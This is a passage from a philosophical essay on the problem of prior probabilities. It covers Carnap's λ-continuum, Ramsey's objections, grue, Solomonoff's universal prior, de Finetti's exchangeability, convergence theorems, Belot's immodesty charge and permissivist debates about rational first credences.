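Here n is the number of individuals observed so far, n_i is the number of those that were of kind i, and λ is a positive number that the user of the rule has to choose. Bradley's learning priors follow the same formula, except that Carnap fixes the starting probability of each kind at 1/k. Writing the formula as a weighted average shows what λ does:

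n/(n + λ) × n_i/n + λ/(n + λ) × 1/k

The observed frequency, n_i/n, comes from experience. Carnap considered 1/k a purely logical factor, since it depends only on how many kinds the language distinguishes. The larger λ is, the longer the logical factor dominates. With two colours, the probabilities that the next ball is black are:

| λ | Before any draw | After 1 black | After 10 black |
|---|---|---|---|
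| 0 | no value | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.955 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.750 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.505 |

If λ is 2, the rule agrees with m*. As λ grows without limit, the rule approaches the measure that gives equal weight to every state-description, under which the baby learns nothing from the first datum. If λ is 0, the rule sets the probability equal to the observed frequency, so after one black ball the baby is certain that the next will be black. Carnap had already rejected this rule in 1945, because someone who has seen three black balls should not be certain about the fourth. The table also includes the three uninformative priors from statistics. The Haldane prior corresponds to a λ of 0, the Jeffreys prior to 1 and the uniform prior to 2.

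### Choosing λ before any experience

Carnap wrote in 1952 that people dissatisfied with an inductive method can exchange it for another, as they would a saw or a car. This doesn't help the baby, which hasn't used any method yet, and it doesn't help adults much. A method's poor record is a reason to abandon it only if the record is a guide to how the method will do in future, and concluding that it is requires an inductive inference, for which one already needs a λ.

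Carnap also worked out which λ would be best if we knew the contents of the urn. Let r be the proportion of black balls, and let S be r² + (1 − r)². If someone replaces each ball after drawing it and uses the rule to estimate the proportions, the average squared error is lowest when:

λ = (1 − S) / (S − 1/2)

This value doesn't depend on the number of draws, but it depends heavily on the urn:

| Proportion of the commoner colour | Best λ |
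|---|---|
| 50% | infinite |
| 60% | 24 |
| 79% | about 2 |
| 90% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0 |

In an urn with equal numbers of each colour, it is best to stay at 1/2 whatever is drawn. In an urn with only one colour, the first ball shows the colour of all the others. So to choose the best λ, the baby would have to know the proportion it is trying to discover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap accepted that for any two methods there are possible worlds in which the first does better, so no method is inferior in every conceivable world.

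Carnap's later work relied less on success and more on what seems reasonable. Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, explains that Carnap tried different values of λ on a range of examples and decided that it should not be much less than 1 or much greater than 2. Since whole numbers are simplest, this left 1 and 2. Maher argues for 2. If black has a starting probability of 1/2, it is natural to spread probability evenly over the possible chances of drawing black. This is equivalent to the equal proportions prior, which Carnap's rule matches only if λ is 2. But someone who spread probability evenly over the squares of the chances would get a different answer, as with the cubes.

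Maher also argues that Carnap was trying to explicate probability, that is, to replace a vague everyday concept with a precise one that fits it well. A value chosen for its fit is not arbitrary. This seems right about what adults mean by "probable". But adults may think that one black ball should count for about this much because of what they have learned from urns, dice and birds, and the baby has learned nothing yet. Maher adds that even an arbitrary choice of λ would leave the resulting probabilities "logical", since they would follow from a definition and not from facts about the world. That is true, but the same is true of a λ of 1,000, so being logical in this sense doesn't make a probability the right one to have.

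### Ramsey's criticism

Ramsey attacked the idea of logical probability in 1926, long before Carnap began working on it. Keynes claimed that people can perceive at least some probability relations directly. In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey replied, "I do not perceive them", and suspected that nobody else did either, since people agree so little about what the relations are. He compared the situation to one in which everyone knew the laws of geometry but nobody could tell whether a given object was round or square.

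Ramsey also noticed that people's agreement about probabilities doesn't fit the view that probability is a logical relation. Everyone gives a tossed coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, although nobody can state exactly what evidence this is relative to. A logical relation should be easiest to see between very simple propositions, such as "this is red" and "that is red", yet nobody claims to know how probable one makes the other. Ramsey could find only four logical relations between this pair: they have the same form, the same predicate and different subjects, and neither settles the other. To estimate the probability, he would imagine knowing just one of them and guess how confident he would be of the other.

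For Ramsey's simple pair, Fa and Fb, one of Carnap's measures gives 1/2 and the other gives 2/3. It is hard to believe that one of these values is visibly correct when a person can consider both and see no reason to prefer either. The criticism still matters well beyond Carnap's system. Hasan calls it a famous difficulty for philosophers who think we can know a priori that a good explanation is probably true.

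A defender of Keynes could answer that there may be no number to perceive, since Keynes thought that many probabilities have no numerical value and that some cannot even be ranked. In his example, someone is about to go for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes thought that rain might then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and that the walker may as well choose arbitrarily whether to take an umbrella.

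Ramsey argued against this too. If we have seen a billion things that are both round and red, the next round thing is surely very likely to be red, so at that point the probability can be compared with numbers. Ramsey found it hard to believe that this suddenly becomes possible at some particular instance, such as the 233rd. Keynes's defender can fairly reply that the change is gradual, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. But if probabilities lack numbers when there is little evidence, the ones most likely to lack them are those the baby has before and just after its first datum.

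Another reply is that people can calculate Carnap's relations from ordinary logical facts, such as how many state-descriptions make a sentence true, so they don't need to perceive them. Ramsey had considered a similar view, on which evidence might justify a certain degree of belief because it consists of a thousand instances of a generalisation, a relation people can easily recognise. He thought this more plausible than Keynes's theory, but objected that it is hard to say which relations justify which degrees of belief, and that any decision about this would be arbitrary. Choosing a value for λ is such a decision.

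### Dependence on language

The values that m* gives also depend on which words the language contains. Suppose we add a predicate for "is heavy" to the language about balls. There are now four kinds, two of which are black: heavy black balls and light black ones. In general, if w of the k kinds are black and we have seen n balls, n_F of them black, Carnap's formula for m* is:

P(next ball is black) = (n_F + w) / (n + k)

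After one black ball, this gives 3/5 instead of 2/3, even though nobody has weighed a ball. With ten predicates there are 1,024 kinds, of which 512 are black, and the probability after one black ball is 513/1,025, or about 0.5005. So a baby with a large vocabulary would learn almost nothing about colour from its first ball. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Imre Lakatos's related point that scientific progress often changes the language of science, which would change how strongly the old evidence supports the old theories.

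Maher replies that this is a fault only of Carnap's early work. In the later system, adding predicates of a new type, such as weight, to the language changes neither λ nor the probabilities for colours. Carnap also stopped giving all colours equal starting probabilities. Each colour's starting probability is instead its share of a "space" of possible colours, so dividing white into ivory and snow white no longer affects the probability of black.

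This solves the problem of added words, but it requires a way to measure the space. Maher uses a cube with axes for red, green and blue light, in which the colour red might take up 1/20 of the volume. Carnap used a different representation, and a colour's share of the space generally depends on the representation. Maher expects any natural representation to agree well enough with our rough sense of how probable each colour is before any evidence. If one didn't, he would look for another that did. But then our rough sense fixes the starting probabilities, and the geometry only makes them precise.

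### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a more serious problem, which does not involve adding words. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with green and blue exchanged.

Suppose that only one emerald has been examined, that it is green, and that a second will be examined after t. For simplicity, every emerald is either green or blue. With a λ of 2, someone whose language has the predicates "green" and "blue" gives the second emerald a probability of 2/3 of being green. Someone whose language has "grue" and "bleen" classifies the first emerald as grue, and so gives the second a probability of 2/3 of being grue. An emerald not examined before t is grue only if it is blue. The two people have the same evidence and use the same rule, but one expects a green emerald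 and the other a blue one.

Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could call "green" a strange predicate for the same reason we might call "grue" strange, which is that its definition mentions a time. They would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise".

Even symmetry, Carnap's strongest requirement, depends on the choice of language. Suppose we examine two emeralds before t and a third after it. In the ordinary language, m* gives "green, green, green" a weight of 1/4 and "green, blue, blue" a weight of 1/12. In the other language, these are "grue, grue, bleen" and "grue, bleen, grue". Both describe two grue emeralds and one bleen one, so symmetry in that language would require equal weights. The weights stay the same under every exchange of state-descriptions only if they are all equal, and someone who uses equal weights never learns, so anyone who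 learns from emeralds has to treat some ways of describing them as better than others.

In his later system, Carnap required the basic predicates to all belong to one "modality", such as colour, shape or weight. "Grue" mixes colour with time, so it cannot be basic. Critics have objected that Carnap never defined a modality precisely, and that someone whose language treats "grue" and "bleen" as basic could count them as a modality. Maher answers that Carnap's examples make the idea clear enough for "readers of good will". They probably do, but these readers are adults who already sort the world by colour, shape and weight. Carnap's rule helps them apply a preference they already share, but it doesn't justify that preference.

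Deductive logic also depends on language, as someone might reply, but in an importantly different way. Eagle notes that whether one sentence is a formal consequence of others is relative to a language, which determines the form of the sentences and the meanings of their parts. But translating a valid argument into another language will not make its premises true and its conclusion false, whereas translating from green to grue can change the probability of the same proposition from 2/3 to 1/3.

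### Solomonoff's prior

Another limitation of Carnap's rules is that they give a law about infinitely many things a probability of zero, which no finite number of observations can raise. On m*, the probability that N balls are all black is 1/(N + 1), which shrinks to zero as N grows. Carnap replied that we should care instead about the probability that the next instance will obey the law, which can be high, but many philosophers still want the law itself to become probable.

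The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that allows this. His *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964) replaced Carnap's simple language with a universal computer, one that can run any program. We write the colours of the balls as a string of digits, with 1 for black and 0 for white. A hypothesis is a program that prints such a string, and a program L bits long has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. If no complete program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1.

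The prior probability of some data is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with those data. The shortest such program has the largest weight, so data with a short description are more probable. Suppose that "print 1 forever" takes 10 bits and "print a single 1, then 0 forever" takes 15. Both fit a black first ball, but the first program has 32 times the weight of the second. If these were the only candidates, the baby would be about 97% sure that the second ball will be black. The law "every ball is black" starts with a positive probability, which approaches 1 as more black balls are drawn.

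The prior also works for irregular data, because a program can contain a list of results and print it. Programs of this kind give equal weight to all lists of the same length, so together they act like the equal sequences prior. That prior becomes one hypothesis among many, and regular data will make that hypothesis less probable.

A simple proof also shows that the method works in the long run. Suppose that some program of L bits prints the actual colours of all the balls. Then the prior probability of the results so far is never less than 2⁻ᴸ. Each time the baby gives the colour that comes next a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the results falls by at least half. This can happen at most L times. If 20 bits are enough to describe the pattern, the baby will make at most 20 such errors, however many balls it sees.

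### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine. A task that takes 10 bits on one machine might take 60 on another, so machines seem to raise the same difficulty as languages. Solomonoff's answer is that a universal machine can imitate any other. If machine U needs a translator of c bits to imitate machine V, then a program of L bits for V becomes a program of at most L + c bits for U. So for any data whatever:

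P_U(data) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × P_V(data)

The same holds in the other direction, possibly with a different c. The two priors therefore never differ by more than a constant factor, however much data arrive. On the new machine, a pattern that took L bits takes at most L + c, so the baby may make c more errors but will still eventually stop making them. Carnap's choice of λ has nothing quite like this guarantee, because his rules cannot learn patterns such as strict alternation between black and white.

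But a constant factor can be enormous. A translator of 100 bits is a very short program, yet it allows the two priors to differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In the earlier example of the two urns, each black ball multiplies the odds of urn A by 3, so overcoming an initial bias of that size would take 64 black balls in a row. The guarantee also permits c extra errors at any time, and the baby's first hundred predictions could easily be among them.

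A much smaller constant can determine what the baby learns from the first datum. Take any universal machine U and build a machine V that works like this. If a program begins with ten 1s, V discards them and runs the rest on U. Otherwise, V prints "black" once and "white" forever after. V is also universal, since it can run any program for U once ten 1s are added to the front. But it gives "black, then white forever" a weight of at least 1,023/1,024. A baby that uses V and sees a black ball will be more than 99.9% sure that the next is white.

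V is an absurd machine, but requiring a simple or natural one doesn't seem to remove the dependence on the choice of machine, because any measure of a machine's simplicity seems to need a further machine or language in which to describe it. "Green until t, then blue" needs a longer program than "always green" on an ordinary computer, because the program has to specify t, but the reverse is true on a machine built for grue and bleen. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to remove the dependence by giving little weight to machines that are hard for others to imitate, but no consistent set of weights of this kind exists for the set of all machines.

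One might also defend a preference for short programs without claiming that the world is simple. There are infinitely many programs but only finitely many of each length. Since their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, very long programs must on the whole get very small ones. This is correct, but it only restricts the prior for sufficiently long programs, so it still allows a prior that favours programs of exactly 10,000 bits over all shorter ones.

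### Why nobody can compute the prior

To calculate the prior probability of some data, we would have to find every program whose output begins with them. We can run programs and record those that succeed, but others will still be running without having printed anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish, and for the same reason none can determine whether a silent program will eventually print the data. Running programs for longer can only raise our estimate of the probability, and we never know how much is missing from it.

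The success of the prior also implies that it is uncomputable. If a program could compute it, we could write a second program that consults the prior at each step and prints whichever colour the prior makes less probable. This second program has some length, L, so the baby can give its next colour a probability of 1/2 or less at most L times. But the baby does so every time, because the program always prints the less probable colour, which is a contradiction.

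The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used a similar construction against Carnap in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proved that for any confirmation function that meets a certain computability condition, as the one based on m* does, there is a computable hypothesis that someone using the function will never come to accept, even if every observation agrees with it. So a baby with a computable prior will be unable to learn some patterns, while one with Solomonoff's prior can learn any computable pattern but has no way of working out what to believe. People can approximate Solomonoff's prior, for example by stopping each program after a fixed time, but any approximation they can compute will also miss some patterns.

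### Is a language a kind of knowledge?

In both proposals, the first probability depends on a choice rather than on evidence. Carnap has to choose a language and a value of λ, and Solomonoff has to choose a machine. If these choices counted as knowledge of the world, the circularity objection would apply to them, because the baby would have had to infer them from earlier data.

A language or a machine doesn't seem to be knowledge. In Easwaran's terms, it is background and not a condition, because the predicate "green" is neither true nor false, and neither is a computer or the number 2. A baby can think in terms of green without believing that emeralds will stay green, and it can give some probability to their turning blue. So the baby could have a language or a machine without having inferred anything.

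However, a background can have the same effect as evidence. Someone with a λ of 20 makes the same predictions about two colours as someone who began with a λ of 0 and then saw ten black balls and ten white ones. The baby with machine V behaves as if a reliable witness had told it that only the first ball is black. An observer who knew only how these babies respond to new balls could not tell whether they had received evidence or had started out that way.

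This limits what the logical account can offer. Keynes wanted people to know how strongly their evidence supports their conclusions. On Carnap's account, once we have chosen a language and a λ of 2, it is true by definition that Fa supports Fb to degree 2/3, and we can work this out without experience. But speakers of the grue language can work out their own probabilities the same way, and those are also true by definition. If such knowledge is enough to make a credence rational, someone who expects a blue emerald is as rational as someone who expects a green one.

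If following from a background is not enough to justify an expectation, some backgrounds must be better than others, for a reason that does not come from experience. Carnap usually treated the choice of a language as a practical matter, and it may be one for scientists who can compare several languages, but a baby does not choose. Its eyes and brain may already group emeralds by colour and ignore when anyone examined them. That would explain why the baby expects the next emerald to be green, but it would not show that the baby has any reason to expect this.

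## Priors as personal opinion

On the subjective account, the baby needs no reason to expect a green emerald. Its first probability is just an opinion, which only has to fit with its other opinions. Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti reached this view separately. Ramsey defined probability as degree of belief in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926. According to Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, only Borel had anticipated this definition, in a 1924 review of Keynes's *Treatise*. De Finetti published a similar definition in *La prévision* (1937), having presented it in lectures in Paris two years earlier.

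### Bets and coherence

Ramsey measured a belief by how far a person would act on it. In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads takes the road that seems more likely to be right, then sees someone across the fields who could give directions. The more confident the traveller is, the shorter the detour they will make to ask. Suppose they value reaching the right place 10 units more than reaching the wrong one, and the inconvenience of the longest detour they would accept is 3 units. If their credence in the road is p, they would lose 10 × (1 − p) units on average by going on without asking. This equals 3 when p is 0.7, so their credence is 0.7.

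Bets can measure credences in the same way. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that a ball is black should pay up to 70p for a bet that returns £1 if it is. Ramsey thought this method sound but inexact, because some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may change a person's opinion. He therefore worked out a more general version based on preferences between outcomes.

Now suppose that someone has a credence of 0.6 that the ball is black and also 0.6 that it is not. They will pay 60p for a £1 bet on each:

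| | Ball is black | Ball is not black |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | +40p | −60p |
| Bet on not black | −60p | +40p |
| Total | −20p | −20p |

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, and will buy or sell a bet that pays £1 on either one at a price in pounds equal to their credence. They would buy both bets for £1.20 and get back only £1, losing 20p whether or not the claim is true. If both credences were 0.4, they would sell both bets for a total of 80p and then have to pay out £1. They can avoid a sure loss only if the two credences add up to 1, and similar arguments support the other rules of probability.

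Someone who values a pair of bets at £1.20, when exactly one of them will pay £1, is valuing the equivalent of £1 in cash at £1.20. Ramsey's complaint about incoherent people is that their choices depend on how someone describes the options, and a person who never gambles could still have this fault.

Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 pass the test, and so do 0.999 and 0.001. Ramsey accepted this, writing that a person's original expectations about an urn may "within the limits of consistency be any he likes". Formal logic is similar, since it covers what follows from premises and not whether the premises are right. Ramsey thought we could in principle work backwards from a person's present credences and all their observations to the credences they started with. He expected natural selection to have shaped these initial credences, which would tend to favour simpler alternatives. But he said that which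 initial credences are justified is "a meaningless question".

If this is right, premise (1) of the circularity objection is false, even in the narrower form that covers only probabilities a person can reason with. The baby's first credence depends on what the baby is like, so the baby doesn't have to know anything to have it, including Keynes's secondary propositions about how strongly one thing supports another. But this also implies that a baby who expects blue emeralds after seeing green ones has made no mistake, provided that its credences are coherent. Subjectivists have tried to make this easier to accept by explaining how people with different opinions can respond to evidence in similar ways, and how evidence can bring their opinions closer together.

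### Exchangeability

De Finetti did not believe in physical chances. Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* quotes his view that probabilistic reasoning "merely stems from our being uncertain about something", whether that is a future event or a forgotten past one. But statisticians often refer to the "unknown probability" of drawing a black ball. If a probability is somebody's opinion, it is hard to see how it could be unknown or how anyone could estimate it from data.

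De Finetti's solution was to replace the unknown chance with a judgement of symmetry. A person's credences about a series of draws are exchangeable if they don't depend on the order of the results. For example, "black, black, white" must have the same probability as "white, black, black". The person doesn't have to think the draws are independent, and usually won't if they hope to learn from them.

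Credences about draws with replacement from one of the two original urns are exchangeable. If each urn has a probability of 1/2, two black balls have a probability of 1/2 × 9/16 + 1/2 × 1/16, or 5/16, and each of the two mixed orders has a probability of 3/16. De Finetti's theorem establishes a converse. If a person's credences are exchangeable over a series that could go on forever, they are always an average of this kind. The probability of any particular sequence of n draws with b black balls is:

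P(sequence) = ∫ θᵇ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵇ dF(θ)

Here θ ranges over the possible proportions from 0 to 1, and F describes how much weight each one gets. The person therefore reasons exactly as if there were a fixed but unknown chance of black, with F as their prior for it. For de Finetti, F is only a convenient summary of the person's opinions about balls. The University of Pittsburgh's *Guide to the Bruno de Finetti Papers, 1924-2000* describes exchangeability as his way of connecting subjective probability with traditional statistics.

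Spreading F's weight evenly gives the equal proportions prior, and putting it all on 1/2 gives the equal sequences prior. The ten-of-each prior is also exchangeable, since both mixed orders have a probability of 10/38, but no choice of F will produce it. Any F that gives black a probability of 1/2 must give two black balls a probability of at least 1/4, because the average of θ² is never less than the square of the average of θ. The ten-of-each prior gives them only 9/38. The theorem doesn't apply to this prior because the barrel will be empty after twenty draws.

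So the baby can reason like a statistician without knowing that any chances exist. But it does need the strong opinion that order is irrelevant, which prevents it from ever learning a pattern such as strict alternation. Carnap treated this symmetry as a requirement of logic, whereas de Finetti treated it as a judgement that a person may or may not make. De Finetti's view fits better with the grue problem, which showed that the symmetry depends on the choice of language.

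### How evidence reduces disagreement

Suppose that Ada and Ben both have exchangeable credences about an urn. Ada's prior is worth 2 imaginary draws, one black and one white. Ben's is worth 100, fifty of each. To predict the next ball, each of them adds the real draws to the imaginary ones. After 8 black balls in 10 draws, Ada's probability is (1 + 8)/(2 + 10) and Ben's is (50 + 8)/(100 + 10):

| Results so far | Ada | Ben | Difference |
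|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 black in 10 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 80 black in 100 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 800 black in 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 8,000 black in 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

Ada and Ben agree about the first ball, but their probabilities then diverge because their priors also include different ways of responding to evidence. With more evidence, their probabilities converge again. After 1,000 draws, Ada's imaginary draws make up about 0.2% of her total and Ben's about 9% of his. Subjectivists defend their view by saying that the priors "wash out", so scientists can begin with personal opinions and still reach results that do not depend on who they are.

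The defence does not help with the first datum, and it does not guarantee convergence by any particular time. If the balls keep coming up black eight times in ten, Ada reaches 0.75 after 10 draws and Ben after 500. After any number of draws, a coherent person could still have hardly begun to learn, as with the slowest of Bradley's learning priors. Eagle concludes that this kind of convergence cannot explain why scientists agree as much as they do now.

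### What the convergence theorems assume

Two kinds of theorem support the claim that priors wash out, and the first concerns agreement between people. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Testing for Priors*, states the best-known result, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Suppose Ben gives a positive probability to every proposition that Ada does. Then Ada is certain that, as they see more and more of the same evidence, the largest difference between their credences in any proposition will shrink to zero.

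Ada and Ben meet this condition, but it is easy to break. Someone who considers all sequences of draws equally probable is certain that exactly half the balls will be black in the long run. Ada gives this a probability of zero, because her credence is spread evenly over all the possible proportions. She and this person agree about which results are possible in any finite number of draws, but after 800 black balls in 1,000, Ada gives the next ball a probability of 0.80 of being black, while the other person still gives it 0.5. If the draws continue like this, they will never agree.

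The condition can also hold in only one direction. Suppose Eve gives a probability of 1/2 to Ada's prior being the right one to use and 1/2 to equal sequences. Someone who uses equal sequences is certain that Eve will come to agree with them, because Eve does not rule out their prior. But Eve gives only a probability of 1/2 that she will.

The other kind of theorem concerns convergence to the truth. *Schnorr randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (2025) cites Joseph Doob's 1949 result that, under mild conditions, a person's credences will concentrate around the true hypothesis unless it belongs to a set to which their prior gave probability zero. That set can be very large. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) gives the example of someone who starts out certain that a coin has a 1/3 chance of landing heads. They will reach the truth if the chance is 1/3 and fail otherwise,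 but they are certain of success because they are certain that the chance is 1/3.

The statistician David Freedman proved in 1963 that when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or an ordinary urn, a prior avoids this failure if it gives positive probability to every range of possible chances, however narrow. This condition is not enough for an urn that might hold balls of infinitely many colours. For any two hypotheses about such an urn, Freedman found that there is a prior that does not rule out the first, but will make a person more and more certain of the second if the first is true. Some priors always lead to the truth for this problem, but they are exceptional.

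So the theorems mostly describe what people expect of themselves. Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability* that nothing external guarantees that these expectations will come true. The theorems do rule out one kind of scepticism, since a person whose credences meet their assumptions cannot also doubt that they will learn from experience in the long run. But that doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust another person's prior.

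### Belot's charge of immodesty

Belot regards this confidence as a fault. An observer watching an endless row of black and white balls might want to know whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block forever. No finite stretch of balls can settle this, because every such stretch could belong to a periodic row or a non-periodic one. Belot calls the observer's prior "open-minded" if, whatever they have seen so far, some further run of balls would raise their credence in a periodic row to at least 1/2 and another would lower it below 1/2.

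An adversary who chooses the balls can keep such an observer undecided forever by repeatedly adding balls that raise the observer's credence to 1/2 or more, then balls that lower it below 1/2. Such rows are also typical in one mathematical sense. Mathematicians call a set of rows "meagre", and treat it as negligible, if the second of two players who take turns adding blocks of any finite length can always keep the finished row out of the set. The rows on which the observer eventually makes up their mind form a meagre set, because on every turn the second player can add a block that raises the observer's credence to 1/2 or more and then lowers it below 1/2. Yet the observer is certain that they will eventually make up their mind.

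The trick that showed Solomonoff's prior to be uncomputable works against every prior, open-minded or not. Suppose the baby considers every proportion of black to white balls equally likely, and the adversary always shows the colour the baby thinks less likely, or white if it thinks them equally likely. The baby starts with a probability of 1/2 for black, so the first ball is white. The probability falls to 1/3, so the second ball is black, which brings it back to 1/2. The colours alternate forever, though the baby gave that sequence a probability of zero. The baby is wrong every time, whether it thinks black at least as likely as white or leans towards white.

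Belot doesn't blame Bayesians for failing at such problems, since every other method fails at them too. He objects that, under the theorems, a Bayesian cannot admit any chance of failure, which rules out "a reasonable epistemological modesty".

Elga replied in 2016 that they forbid it only to people who accept countable additivity. This rule requires the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. De Finetti had rejected the rule. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 1/2 to "every ball will be black" and 1/2 to "a white ball will turn up at some point". They have no idea when the first white ball would come, so they give every position the same probability, which has to be zero. Countable additivity rules this out, because the zeros would have to add up to 1/2. Without the rule, the observer is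 coherent. Seeing a thousand black balls doesn't change their credence, since they were already sure that any white ball would come later than that. If every ball is black, their credence in this will stay at 1/2 forever. They know this from the start, so they give a probability of 1/2 to never reaching the truth.

This observer is modest, but has lost the convergence that subjectivists wanted to rely on. Elga denies that giving up countable additivity makes Bayesians more vulnerable to the charge of subjectivity. He seems to be right, since the convergence theorems only concerned people's expectations about themselves.

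Others have questioned how much Belot's examples matter. Huttegger (2015) argues in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that the worry largely disappears if we consider a very large but finite number of observations. Zaffora Blando finds that, for several natural kinds of question, the rows on which a Bayesian succeeds are also typical in Belot's sense. However, every sufficiently complex class of questions includes some for which failure is typical.

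Belot's sense of "typical" is also a strange guide to what to expect. As Zaffora Blando notes, the rows in which the proportion of black balls settles at 1/2 form a meagre set, so anyone who expected only typical rows would be certain that the proportion of heads in fair coin tosses will never settle at 1/2. But Belot's complaint does not depend entirely on this notion, because a person might reasonably want to give failure some small probability without thinking it typical.

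### Does the evidence support only one opinion?

If people with different priors can disagree indefinitely, it matters whether more than one of them can be rational. Permissivists deny what Eagle calls "Uniqueness", the view that there is only one rational response to any given body of evidence.

Conspiracy theorists are a difficult case for permissivists. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.99 that a secret group fakes all official records, and that this theory predicts exactly the records we would see if they were genuine. Every record is then equally likely on both hypotheses, so no record will ever change the 0.99. Belot gives a more innocent example, in which someone sees only the results of coin tosses and has to judge whether the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The results will reveal the coin's bias but never its denomination. Evidence can't wash out a prior when the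 hypotheses predict the same evidence. The conspiracy theorist is coherent and conditionalizes correctly, so if anything is wrong with them, it must be their prior.

A supporter of Uniqueness can say that 0.99 was an irrational starting point, but must then say what the rational one is, and nobody has found a convincing way to construct it. Some, such as Roger White, hold that it exists but that people cannot always tell what it is. Eagle finds it implausible that people can never reasonably disagree about what a piece of evidence shows.

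Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, gives an example of such disagreement from the days after the 2020 American presidential election. Pettigrew and his friends followed the same results on the same websites. The uncounted districts seemed to favour Joe Biden, but the experts who said so had just been wrong about several other predictions. Some of the friends were nearly certain that Biden would win and others were not, and it is hard to believe that only one precise level of confidence was reasonable. Pettigrew's six-year-old godson knew only the names of the three candidates, so he faced the familiar problem of how to divide up the possibilities. Pettigrew sees no reason why the boy must prefer one division to another.

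White has objected that permissivism makes opinions arbitrary. Suppose a scientist takes some result as evidence for a theory, but would have taken it as evidence against the theory if they had gone to a different graduate school. If both attitudes are rational, and the scientist chose the school for its weather, it seems strange for them to keep trusting their own attitude. Eagle replies that adopting a standard of evidence involves regarding it as a guide to the truth. By the scientist's standards, people from the other school are likely to be wrong, and there is no neutral standard to appeal to.

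This explains how the scientist can remain confident, but the conspiracy theorist could say the same. Eagle also suggests that training and instinct lead most scientists to similar standards. That may well be true, and it would explain why they agree, but it gives outsiders no reason to adopt those standards.

### Epistemic risk

Pettigrew looks for a reason why several priors can be rational, beyond the lack of a reason to choose among them. He takes it from the philosopher William James, who observed that people have two aims in forming beliefs, to believe truths and to avoid errors. Someone who cares more about believing truths will take risks that someone who cares more about avoiding errors will not. James thought both attitudes were reasonable.

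In Pettigrew (2025), *The initial point of view*, a character named Verity knows only that something is red, blue or yellow, and gives red a probability of 0.9 and the other colours 0.05 each. A character named Kingdon protests that these credences are "surely irrational". Verity answers that she is a risk-seeker. We can compare her with someone cautious, who gives each colour 1/3, by adding up the squared errors for the three colours:

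| True colour | Verity's penalty | Cautious person's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.015 | 0.667 |
| Blue | 1.715 | 0.667 |
| Yellow | 1.715 | 0.667 |

Before there is any evidence, neither of them has probabilities with which to calculate expected penalties, so Pettigrew uses a rule that doesn't require them. The person lists each option's possible penalties from best to worst, gives each place in the list a weight, and chooses the option with the lowest weighted total. With weights of 0.9 for the best case and 0.05 for each of the others, Verity's credences have a weighted total of 0.9 × 0.015 + 0.1 × 1.715, or 0.185. The cautious credences get 0.667. Complete certainty of red, with a penalty of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, gets 0.2. So Verity's credences are the best choice for these weights. Equal weights, or weights that favour the worst cases, lead to 1/3 for each colour.

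Pettigrew once argued that everyone should spread their first credences evenly, but now thinks that only sufficiently cautious people have to. Like ur-priors, these first credences need not be ones anyone ever held.

The rule explains why Verity takes a risk, but not why she favours red. A credence of 0.9 in blue or in yellow gets the same total, and Pettigrew accepts that all three are permissible for her. Kingdon could answer that it is irrational for her to be so confident of red when the same attitude to risk would equally allow her to be confident of blue.

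The same problem affects learning. Suppose the baby applies the rule to the four possible sequences of two balls. If it is cautious, it gives each sequence 1/4, which is the equal sequences prior, and the first ball teaches it nothing about the second. If it gives the best case a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it must give one sequence a credence of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, but it may choose which sequence gets 0.7. If it chooses "black, black", seeing a black ball raises its probability for a second one to 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. If it chooses "black, white", seeing a black ball lowers that probability to 0.125. The baby's attitude to risk doesn't favour either choice.

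### Not knowing one's own prior

The view that a first probability only expresses an opinion requires the person to have one. Lopez-Wild is sympathetic to the subjective account but points out that people are often unsure which prior expresses what they think. Ada might have trouble saying whether her prior is worth 2 imaginary draws or 3. The problem is much worse for statisticians estimating a distribution of completely unknown shape, because a prior for it generally involves infinitely many numbers. In practice, they choose a prior that is easy to calculate with and behaves well, but it only partly represents their beliefs. Ramsey had also acknowledged that a degree of belief has no precise meaning until we specify how to measure it.

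Lopez-Wild suggests starting from what would surprise a person. Someone about to toss a strangely shaped coin may have no exact credences, but may still be sure that a long run of heads, or strict alternation between heads and tails, would surprise them. They set up a procedure that lists longer and longer surprising sequences. A prior is compatible with the procedure if it gives the sequences at step n a total probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. Lopez-Wild proves that there is always at least one compatible prior that a computer could calculate.

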